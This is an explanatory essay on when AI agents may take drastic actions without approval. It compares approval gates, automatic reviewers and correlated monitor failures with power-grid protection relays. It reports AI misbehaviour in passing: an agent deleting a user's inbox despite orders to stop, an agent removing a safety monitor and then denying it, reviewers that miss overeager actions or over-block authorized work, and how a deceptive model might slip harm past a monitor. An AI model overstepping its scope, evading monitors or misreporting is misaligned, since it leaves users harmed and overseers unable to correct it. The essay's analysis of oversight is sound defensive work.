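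Suppose the agent puts the chance of a break-in at 0.50. Compared with leaving the payment server alone, isolating it gains $1.8 million if the break-in is real and loses $200,000 if it isn't. Acting without asking is worth $800,000 on average. An engineer who answers at once and is always right raises that to $900,000, a gain of $100,000. If the engineer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way the truth lies, the value of asking in millions of dollars is:

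0.5 × (1 − e) × 1.8 − 0.5 × e × 0.2 = 0.9 − e

The gain from asking shrinks to $50,000 if the engineer is wrong 5% of the time and disappears at 10%. At 20%, asking is $100,000 worse than acting alone, even with no delay.

Asking is more valuable when the action is wiping the server. At the same probability, an agent that couldn't ask would not wipe it, because a mistaken wipe costs $2 million. Asking is still worth $520,000 even if the engineer is wrong 20% of the time. So a mediocre reviewer can be well worth consulting about the most destructive action, even if consulting the same reviewer about a milder one does more harm than good.

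The original game needs a human who is at least somewhat rational, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always rely on this. Even a rational human may not help if the agent knows something the human doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a failing shelf bracket. A fast grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a problem at 30%, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. In this model the robot can only go ahead or ask. It predicts that she would approve, so it goes ahead without asking.

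The failure disappears if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the request itself is then evidence of a hazard. Requests from an agent that asks about everything don't give its reviewer this evidence.

### How carefully do people review?

Constant requests may also wear the reviewer out, a problem called approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates its effect. An AI model scored 125 possible actions by an agent for risk, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ requests was:

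r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When C was 25, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then went ahead without review.

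An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of harmless actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100.

These results follow from the reliability curve that Turan assumed. The simulation didn't test any tired people, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with human participants.

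Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a study, of 1,053 paid professional testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

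The decline fits Turan's model, but in that model a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Sending them fewer requests would therefore have helped only a little. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Real users approve 97% of individual requests, which proves little because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so people may review more critically when they're asked to approve a whole piece of work.

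Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Yan compared three arrangements:

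| Arrangement | People | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model decides which actions need approval | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model sent all seven overreaching actions to the person, so every failure in that group was a human approval. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When overreaching actions then came to them for a decision, they approved 133 of 199 (67%), compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. In 56 of these cases, the participant had said before the test that an agent should never take that action, but participants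 still approved 24 of them.

Fatigue alone can't explain this, because the third group, who set rules, saw fewer requests and approved a larger share of them. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and the third group's approval rate covers only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Their blocking was significantly weaker than the first group's, but the difference from the second group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

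Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions of each action instead of computer commands, blocked far more than Anthropic's testers. The plain descriptions may have helped, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Error rates like these change the agent's threshold a great deal. The people who approved every action wrongly allowed about 40% of overreaching actions and wrongly refused about 6% of necessary ones. Suppose the on-call engineer is no better and answers in two minutes, during which a real thief takes $20,000 worth of data. Asking about isolating the server then has an expected loss of:

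p × $20,000 + (1 − p) × 0.40 × $200,000 + p × 0.06 × $1,780,000

The three terms are the harm during the wait, the mistaken approvals and the mistaken refusals. Acting alone is better once p is above about 0.49, whereas with an infallible engineer p would have to be above 0.91. For wiping the server, the threshold falls only from 0.99 to about 0.90. An experienced engineer should do better than volunteers planning a trip, but a company that has never measured how often its reviewers are wrong can't know which threshold to use.

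### A request to wait is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". According to Yan, the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Unlike an approval gate, Yue's instruction was only text in the model's input. A model can disregard such text, or lose it when the software condenses a long conversation. Her orders to stop had the same weakness, because they also relied on the agent to obey them. A control-room operator can open a breaker whether or not the relay has detected a fault. An agent's owner needs a similar control, such as a switch that ends the program or cuts off its access to the inbox.

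### Automatic reviewers

Several companies now have an AI model decide whether to allow or block an agent's actions. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. A separate AI model, called a classifier, checks most other actions.

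Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first stage has flagged. Wrongful blocks lead to missed trips and wrongful approvals to false ones:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
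| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The software blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage, like a second relay in series, reduces wrongful blocks but lets through more actions that should be blocked. The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions. The second comes from only 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The 17% is therefore about nine mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

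In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Auto mode did better in the later study with paid testers, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Those commands were clearly dangerous, while the earlier 52 came from an agent trying to help, so we can't tell from the two miss rates how much the classifier improved. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those with human approval, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But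 users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any request to act outside it. In a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

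In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificially created overeager actions. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless.

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI requires a person's approval for some actions and uses a model to help decide which ones. A developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, while scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so an AI judge assesses each click to decide whether it needs approval.

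An automatic reviewer can answer in seconds, so the agent on the payment server almost always has time to wait for one. But the reviewer may be too cautious and block justified isolations. Some models in SteerBench-Work held more than a quarter of authorized work. The reviewer also lacks information that the engineer might remember, such as that a contractor was due to move the backups.

### Two votes out of three

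If no single reviewer is good enough, a company can combine several. Engineers do the same with relays. Adding a third relay to the earlier example, in which each has an independent 1% chance of either error, avoids the tradeoff between parallel and series pairs:

| Relays that must agree to trip | False trips | Missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
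| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The group of three goes wrong only if at least two relays make the same mistake, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

In *Line Protection*, Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2011) estimate how voting between relays affects false and missed trips on a real transmission line. They work for a relay manufacturer and combined field data with their own estimates of how often each component fails. Two relay systems, either of which could trip the line, would cause a false trip about once in 37 years, compared with about once in 1,100 years for three complete systems with two-of-three voting. The rate of missed trips hardly changed, because most of the remaining ones came from breakers that failed to interrupt the current, which voting between relays can't prevent.

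Those figures leave out mistakes that affect all three systems at once. When Schweitzer and colleagues included them, false trips doubled and the chance of a missed trip rose 7.3-fold. Nearly all the shared mistakes came from wrong settings or flawed designs rather than faulty hardware. Buying relays from different manufacturers would therefore do little to prevent them, and may lead to more wrong settings because engineers have to learn two products. Careful review of settings and designs and thorough testing removed most of the added risk.

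A company could let its agent isolate the payment server if any two of the agent, an automatic reviewer and the engineer agree. The agent could then act while the engineer is asleep if the reviewer agreed, and if the reviewer disagreed, the engineer would have the deciding vote. But all the voters must be able to detect the problem. Schweitzer and colleagues warn that if two of three relays aren't sensitive enough to detect a faint fault, they will outvote the one that is. Similarly, an automatic reviewer that can't see the server's outgoing traffic would vote against isolating it.

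### When the checkers make the same mistake

Suppose a company passes each action through two reviewers, one that misses 17% of harmful actions and another that misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.17 × 0.10, or 1.7%. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio to measure how far a pair departs from this. For two reviewers, it is:

ρ = (share of harmful actions that both miss) / (first miss rate × second miss rate)

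A ratio of 1 means the mistakes are independent. If the ratio is 3, 5.1% of harmful actions get past both reviewers, because the second misses 30% of those the first missed. The worst possible ratio for this pair is about 5.9. At that ratio, the first reviewer misses everything the second misses, so the company gains nothing by adding the first reviewer to the second.

Ghanem divides the rate at which a reviewer misses its own agent's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. A reviewer that misses 30% of the harmful actions its own agent proposes, but 10% of those in a general test, has a ratio of 3.

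The ratio can exceed 1 even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Say that half of harmful actions are obvious and half are subtle. The first reviewer misses 2% of the obvious ones and 32% of the subtle ones, and the second misses 1% and 19%. Their overall miss rates are still 17% and 10%. But 0.02% of the obvious actions and 6.08% of the subtle ones get past both reviewers, which averages 3.05%, for a ratio of about 1.8.

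Anthropic's study with paid testers shows a similar pattern between people and a machine. The testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 it allowed (5%). As a second check behind auto mode, they would have caught very little of what it missed. The ratio is 1.1, but it couldn't have been higher than 1.16 because the testers missed 86% of all the commands, so the low value isn't reassuring. A company should therefore look at both the ratio and how many of the first reviewer's mistakes the second one catches.

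Ghanem hypothesizes that the ratio is higher when the agent and the reviewer have the same training data or come from the same family of models. Nobody has yet measured this across models that build, defend and test the same software, but research on AI-written programs is consistent with the hypothesis. In one experiment Ghanem cites, programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote of five gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

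### What makes a second opinion independent

The easiest remedy to try is a reviewer built on a different model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, ran Claude Code's auto mode with a GPT model as the classifier, so the reviewer can come from a different company than the agent. But models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Ghanem also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A company therefore has to measure the ratio for each pair of agent and reviewer, and again whenever either model changes.

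Fixed rules don't share a model's assumptions. The software on the payment server could refuse any command to wipe it unless another machine held a complete, tested copy of its records. This rule would work even if the agent and an AI reviewer had both misread the logs. Ghanem notes that the weakness of such tools is that they don't cover dangers nobody thought to write down.

A person is trained very differently from a model, but reading the model's conclusion first can cost them their independent judgement. If the request on the engineer's phone begins "Confirmed break-in, approve isolation", the engineer may look only for evidence that supports it. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Earlier research found that requiring this step reduced people's reliance on AI advice, but nobody has tested whether it lowers the coincident-failure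 ratio.

Anthropic protects its classifier in a similar way, by removing the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. The classifier sees only what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach it. When Anthropic left the explanations and results in, the classifier performed worse on the overeager actions.

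But withholding too much would recreate the problem of the warehouse operator, who approved the grasp because she couldn't see the broken bracket. The engineer needs the evidence that only the agent has found, such as the new administrator account and the volume of outgoing data, without the agent's interpretation of it. The agent could show the engineer those records, ask whether they look like a break-in, and reveal its estimate only after the engineer has answered. If the two disagree, the engineer can look for what one of them has missed. This takes longer than pressing "approve", and the company has to include the extra minutes when it calculates the harm from waiting.

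## Which drastic actions can people authorise in advance?

The engineer on call may need several minutes at 3:10 a.m. to weigh the evidence about the payment server. Much of that thinking doesn't depend on what happens that night, so the company can do it in working hours. It can decide which measurements would justify isolating the server, write the decision down and let software carry it out. Power companies do the same for emergencies that develop too fast for people to handle. Staff study the emergency beforehand, choose the response and set the equipment to act without further approval.

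### Cutting off customers in stages

When a large power station drops out, the remaining generators cover the shortage from the energy of their own rotation. They slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. If nothing else responds, the initial rate of fall is:

rate = f₀ × s / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and s is the shortage as a share of the running generators' capacity. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotors could supply full output. With a normal frequency of 50 hertz, a 10% shortage and an H of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second and reaches 48.8 hertz in just under two seconds. Batteries and fast generators slow the fall in practice, but no control room could choose which districts to cut off in that time.

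Underfrequency relays make the cut instead. Britain's Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies connected to the network, sets nine stages for England and Wales:

| Frequency (hertz) | Share of demand cut | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 48.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 | 5% | 10% |
| 48.7 | 10% | 20% |
| 48.6 | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.5 | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.4 | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 48.2 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.0 | 5% | 55% |
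| 47.8 | 5% | 60% |

Each relay measures the frequency at its own location and needs no outside message or information about how much generation has been lost. If the shortage is 8% of demand, the first stage disconnects 5% of demand, and the frequency keeps falling, but more slowly. The second stage disconnects another 5%, which leaves a small surplus of generation, and the frequency recovers before the third stage operates. On 9 August 2019, the first stage alone was enough.

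The relay only compares two numbers. People made the difficult decisions years earlier, including how much demand to cut at each step and which customers would lose power. They could leave the rest to a relay because a falling frequency almost always means a shortage of power. The retailer has no measurement that reliable, so its engineers would have to combine several.

### Schemes that operators arm

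Load shedding is always enabled, but operators switch some other automatic responses on and off as conditions change. North American engineers call these switchable responses remedial action schemes. Each scheme detects a particular condition that engineers have studied and takes a specific action, such as tripping a generator.

Suppose two lines carry 2,000 megawatts from a group of hydroelectric stations to a city, and either line can carry 1,400 alone. If one fails, the other is overloaded by 600 megawatts. The operators could limit the flow to 1,400 and waste much of the lines' capacity, or they could arm a scheme that automatically trips (disconnects) 600 megawatts of generators as soon as either line fails. When the flow is below 1,400, they don't need the scheme, so they disarm it and a false signal can't trip the generators. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of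 the grid in the American Northwest, trips generators this way to protect the lines to California.

Arming lets people contribute what they know before an alarm. At the retailer, whoever approved the contractor's new backup could disarm the isolation of the payment server for that address and that night only. The agent would then have the fact it lacked at 3:10 a.m. But people forget to re-arm, as the analyst in the 2003 blackout forgot to restart a model's automatic updates, so the disarming should end by itself after a few hours.

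A prearranged action can also make an emergency worse. On 8 September 2011, after a major line in Arizona tripped, a remedial action scheme east of San Diego disconnected two generators in Mexico and then a line that was helping to supply the area, so more power had to come in from the north. A second automatic scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear plant, responded to the heavy flow by cutting that connection too, and San Diego lost power. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers across the region. Federal investigators criticised the utilities for not properly studying and coordinating these schemes.

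NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, requires engineers to examine what happens if a scheme fails to operate and what happens if it operates when it shouldn't. An owner can do the same for any permission it gives an agent. The second case is easy to neglect because people write permissions with a real emergency in mind.

### Four and a half minutes in Texas

Some emergencies unfold slowly enough for people to shed load themselves, if they already have the authority. In February 2021, a winter storm shut down power stations and gas wells across Texas while demand for heating soared. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), the official report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, covers what followed.

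At about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, ordered local utilities to cut off 1,000 megawatts of demand. Generators kept failing and the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, kept falling, so the operators ordered larger cuts. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, reaching the nine-minute limit, protective relays could have begun disconnecting more power stations, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

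Texas also had automatic load shedding, set to cut 5% of load at 59.3 hertz and a further 10% at each of 58.9 and 58.5. It did not operate, because the frequency fell only to 59.302. The generators' timers started at 59.4 hertz, so a frequency that stayed between 59.3 and 59.4 could have tripped power stations without triggering any automatic load shedding. Only the operators could shed load in that range. A retailer's triggers may leave a similar gap. If the agent may act only when data leaves faster than a certain rate, a thief can keep taking data just below that rate.

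The operators prevented a total collapse by cutting off as much as 20,000 megawatts, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days. Utilities had meant to rotate the cuts so that nobody was without heating for long, but the cuts were too deep and too many circuits were off limits, either because they supplied hospitals and other critical users or because the automatic scheme depended on them.

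The list of critical users was also incomplete. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed had no protection from load shedding, so some of the cuts stopped gas from reaching power stations. The retailer could make the same mistake if it let an agent disable accounts during a break-in without exempting the accounts of the engineers who would have to restore the others.

The investigators also recommended keeping the circuits for manual cuts separate from those that the automatic relays would need. Otherwise operators can unknowingly cut the circuits reserved for the last line of defence. Likewise, if the agent and an engineer can both block traffic, the engineer's improvised changes should not disable the rule that the agent's block relies on.

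### Who answers for ordering a blackout?

Grid operators don't need a manager's permission to shed load. NERC's standards make them responsible for acting when the system is in danger. But an operator who can be sued or dismissed for cutting off a city's power may hesitate to use that authority.

The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to state publicly that shedding load in this way is not a sign of operator failure. The protection would cover only what the guidelines allow, so someone other than the operator would have to review them in advance.

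Training can make an agent hesitate, much as the fear of losing a job can make a person hesitate. At a threshold of 25%, up to three in four isolations will turn out to be unnecessary even if the agent follows its instructions perfectly. If a developer penalises the agent for each of these, it will learn not to isolate anything. The developer should instead score the agent on whether the evidence at the time met the conditions its owner had set.

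The employee who signs the authorisation needs similar protection. If the company blames that person for the first night of lost sales, the next person to hold the job will require approval for every action, which will delay the response to the next break-in. The company can reasonably blame someone for setting a trigger carelessly or failing to review it, but not just because a sensible trigger was wrong once.

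### Security software that already acts alone

Many companies already let software isolate machines and disable accounts. Microsoft's version, called automatic attack disruption, combines warnings from email, devices and accounts. When these indicate that an attack is under way, the software can disable a user's account or contain a device by telling the other protected machines to refuse its connections. Administrators can exempt particular accounts and machines beforehand and reverse the software's actions from a central list.

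Microsoft describes the signals behind these actions as high-confidence, but that is not an error rate. A vendor that gives a figure would also need to define it. If a vendor advertised 99% accuracy and meant only that the software leaves 99% of harmless machines alone, a company with 5,000 machines could expect about 50 needless containments each time the software checked them all. A customer should ask for the number of needless containments per thousand machines per year, which it can multiply by what each one would cost it.

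Actions authorised in advance have gone wrong on a large scale. In April 2025, Microsoft's login service, Entra, wrongly warned that the passwords of employees at many companies had leaked. These companies had set their systems to block high-risk accounts automatically, so the warnings locked employees out. Microsoft said it had recorded some users' login tokens by mistake, and that cancelling the tokens had triggered the warnings. Administrators could restore access by marking each user as safe.

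An earlier failure was harder to reverse. On 13 January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender caused a rule against malicious documents to delete shortcuts to ordinary programs from users' computers. The rule was meant to block dangerous behaviour, so customers who switched it on had little reason to expect it to delete files. Microsoft published a script to recreate the shortcuts, but the script couldn't recover all of them. An authorisation should therefore name the commands the software may use, because stating the software's purpose doesn't by itself limit the damage.

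### What developers tell their models

A company that writes such an authorisation for an AI agent also has to consider the rules the agent's developer trained it to follow. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, requires a scope that the model and the user both understand. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes flights, a hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm them.

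OpenAI forbids the model from stepping outside the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, and says "no exceptions apply". If the model can't finish the task within the scope, it must ask for a wider one. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any other agents it uses must keep to the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

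Within its authorised scope, the model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially those it can reverse without the user's help. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it may save a copy, do a trial run or write down how to repair the damage.

Under these rules, an agent whose scope covers reading the payment server's logs, but not its network connections, has to let the theft continue while it calls for help. OpenAI accepts such missed trips in exchange for fewer false ones. It makes the same choice elsewhere in the document, where a model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. The owner can avoid most of the harm by adding the emergency action to the scope beforehand. If the owner forgets, the agent can't take that action, because the rule has no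 exceptions.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version puts more weight on judgement. Under it, models should understand people's intentions well enough to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with an earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

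OpenAI's Model Spec used to put the principle of limiting an agent's side effects, such as deleted files or money spent, at the "root" level, which nobody can override. The principle is now at the "user" level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, some side effects now need explicit and specific permission, including burdens on the user well beyond what the request naturally implies and harm to other people beyond what social norms accept. A general instruction to "keep the server safe" would probably not be specific enough to cover a night without card payments.

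The new version also has a root-level principle on human oversight. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, and must treat its own judgement as fallible even when it is highly confident. It should raise any disagreement through legitimate channels. So if the engineer reconnects the payment server, the agent may object, but it may not cut the server off another way. Mowshowitz mentions a related new rule against delegating work to get round a prohibition.

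AI models may not follow a published rule. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the rulebook. A week before the rulebook came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The limits on a drastic action should therefore also be built into the approval gate, where software can enforce them whatever the model has learned.

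### Rules or judgement?

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, leaves more to the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. They compare Claude, the company's AI model, to an experienced professional who doesn't work from a checklist. They also worry that narrow rules can generalise badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, may come to put protecting itself above helping.

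The constitution's advice on long autonomous tasks resembles the calculation that includes the harm from delay. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question while continuing other work or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should take special care before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. When it disagrees with them, it should object or decline to take part rather than intervene on its own.

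A test based on what people would forbid is more flexible than OpenAI's agreed scope, but the agent has to predict what they would forbid. It might reason that no sensible owner would object to isolating a server during a theft. That may be right, but if the agent is wrong about the theft, it will probably be wrong about the owner's response too, because it bases both judgments on the same logs.

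Askell and Carlsmith say clear rules are better when mistakes would be so harmful that people need to predict and check the model's behaviour, when the model's own judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give others an incentive to manipulate it. Wiping the payment server meets all three conditions. A mistake could destroy records for good, agents' confidence is often far too high, and an intruder hoping to erase evidence of a break-in could try to provoke the agent into wiping the server. Blocking one address for ten minutes meets none of them very strongly, so the company can leave that to the agent.

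Letting an agent use its judgement can help in emergencies that nobody foresaw, which is the usual argument against strict rules, but losses from needless action can cancel that benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent handles 1,000 alerts, of which five call for a step that its owner never listed. Under a strict rule, the company loses $1 million on each of the five, or $5 million in total. An agent free to use its judgement handles four of them correctly and loses $1 million on the other. But if it also takes unlisted steps needlessly in 2% of the remaining 995 alerts, at $200,000 each, that costs about $4 million more and cancels the advantage. The total loss would be about $3 million if the rate were 1%, and about $21 million if it were 10%.

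Tests designed to tempt coding agents have found rates of overstepping from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model, so the argument can't be settled in general. A strict company can still reduce the losses its strictness causes by reviewing each request for a permission the agent doesn't have and deciding whether to grant it in future. The five unforeseen emergencies in 1,000 might then fall to two or three, while the harm from overstepping stays the same.

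Askell and Carlsmith also say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that the risk of being too cautious is as real as the risk of causing harm. An owner who authorises no drastic actions in advance is choosing to let a theft continue until somebody answers the phone.

In Yan's experiment, the people who set rules beforehand blocked the fewest overreaching actions. This may not be strong evidence against deciding in advance, because most of their rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision until the agent made a request. Their rules also covered very broad categories, such as "deleting". A grid operator's rule covering all disconnections would work no better.

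Consumer products now offer similar choices. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that can act on their own within limits their users define. Users can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. If most people choose "ask" here too, safety will depend heavily on that check.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. It also requires those people to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. An amendment in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

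The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and that rule has exceptions. For everything else, human oversight must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system works. An automatic action with a tested limit and a way to stop it could therefore satisfy the Act.

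The EU AI Act lists AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. Its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so the retailer's agent would probably not qualify as high-risk. The retailer would then have to set most of the agent's limits itself.

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers factories, power stations and other industrial sites. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in decisions and to build in failsafes, so that a site can keep running safely if its AI goes wrong. Their guidance isn't law, and it doesn't specify what evidence should trigger a particular action or how long the action should last, both of which an authorisation has to settle.

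### An authorisation for the payment server

The retailer could write something like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A separate network device measures at least 200 megabytes in a minute going to an address the server has never contacted, and the server has an administrator account less than 24 hours old |
| Permitted action | Block the address at once and call the engineer. If card data is still leaving two minutes after the block, and nobody has answered within five minutes of the call, isolate the server |
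| Limit | This server only, and one isolation a night. No wiping, deleting or changing accounts. No further isolation once a person has reconnected the server |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or earlier if the company changes its backup arrangements or normal traffic comes within 30% of the trigger |
| Notification | Call the engineer, then a second engineer after five minutes, and repeat every ten minutes. Send the measurements, their times and every action taken |
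| Undo | Either engineer can lift the block or reconnect the server with one command that doesn't depend on the agent. Staff test the command every month |

Blocking requires less evidence than isolating the server. If a mistaken block delays a backup and costs $500, while five minutes of theft costs $50,000, blocking without waiting is justified when the probability of theft exceeds 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. Even a detector whose alarms are right only 9% of the time meets that threshold. Isolating the server costs far more, so the agent first has to see the block fail.

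Before signing, the company can replay last year's logs to see how often the agent would have isolated the server. Suppose it would have done so needlessly three times, and an engineer would have reconnected the server after an hour each time. At $25,000 an hour, the company would lose $75,000 a year in sales. Suppose also that a thief gets past the block once in five years. Isolating the server then saves $600,000 worth of card numbers and loses $25,000 in sales, a gain of $575,000, or $115,000 a year on average. Subtracting the $75,000 leaves the authorisation worth $40,000 a year. With five needless isolations a year, it would lose $10,000 a year, and the company should make the trigger stricter.

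Most of these terms would fit the kind of record OpenAI suggests for a scope, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. The approval gate can check actions against this record and block any that fall outside it. The company should store the record where the agent can't edit it, and list who may disarm the trigger and for how long.

The expiry date applies to the agent's permission, so the company must separately decide what happens to an isolated server if nobody answers the phone. Reconnecting it automatically after an hour would usually be a mistake, because an hour of theft costs far more than an hour of lost sales. The server should stay isolated unless the chance of a break-in has fallen below about 4%. If the agent's shutdown timer runs out in the meantime, the agent stops but the server remains cut off, so the engineers' command to reconnect it must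 work without the agent.

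## Can an agent be tested and audited the way a relay is?

Every month, staff can test the command that reconnects the payment server, because it should do the same thing each time. It is harder to test whether the agent will keep to its authorisation in a situation nobody planned for. Engineers let a relay act alone only after checking it, and they check it again after it trips.

### Why engineers trust a relay

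A relay only has to choose whether to trip, and an engineer can work out the right choice from physics. On a line with 0.3 ohms per kilometre, a solid short circuit 78 kilometres away measures 23.4 ohms, and one 82 kilometres away measures 24.6. A relay whose first zone reaches 24 ohms should trip instantly for the first fault and wait for the second. Before the relay enters service, a technician can feed it the voltages and currents of both faults and time its response. Laboratories can also connect commercial relays to a computer simulation of a whole grid, as Subramaniam Rajkumar, Tealane and colleagues (2020) did in *Cyber Attacks on Power System Automation and Protection and Impact Analysis*.

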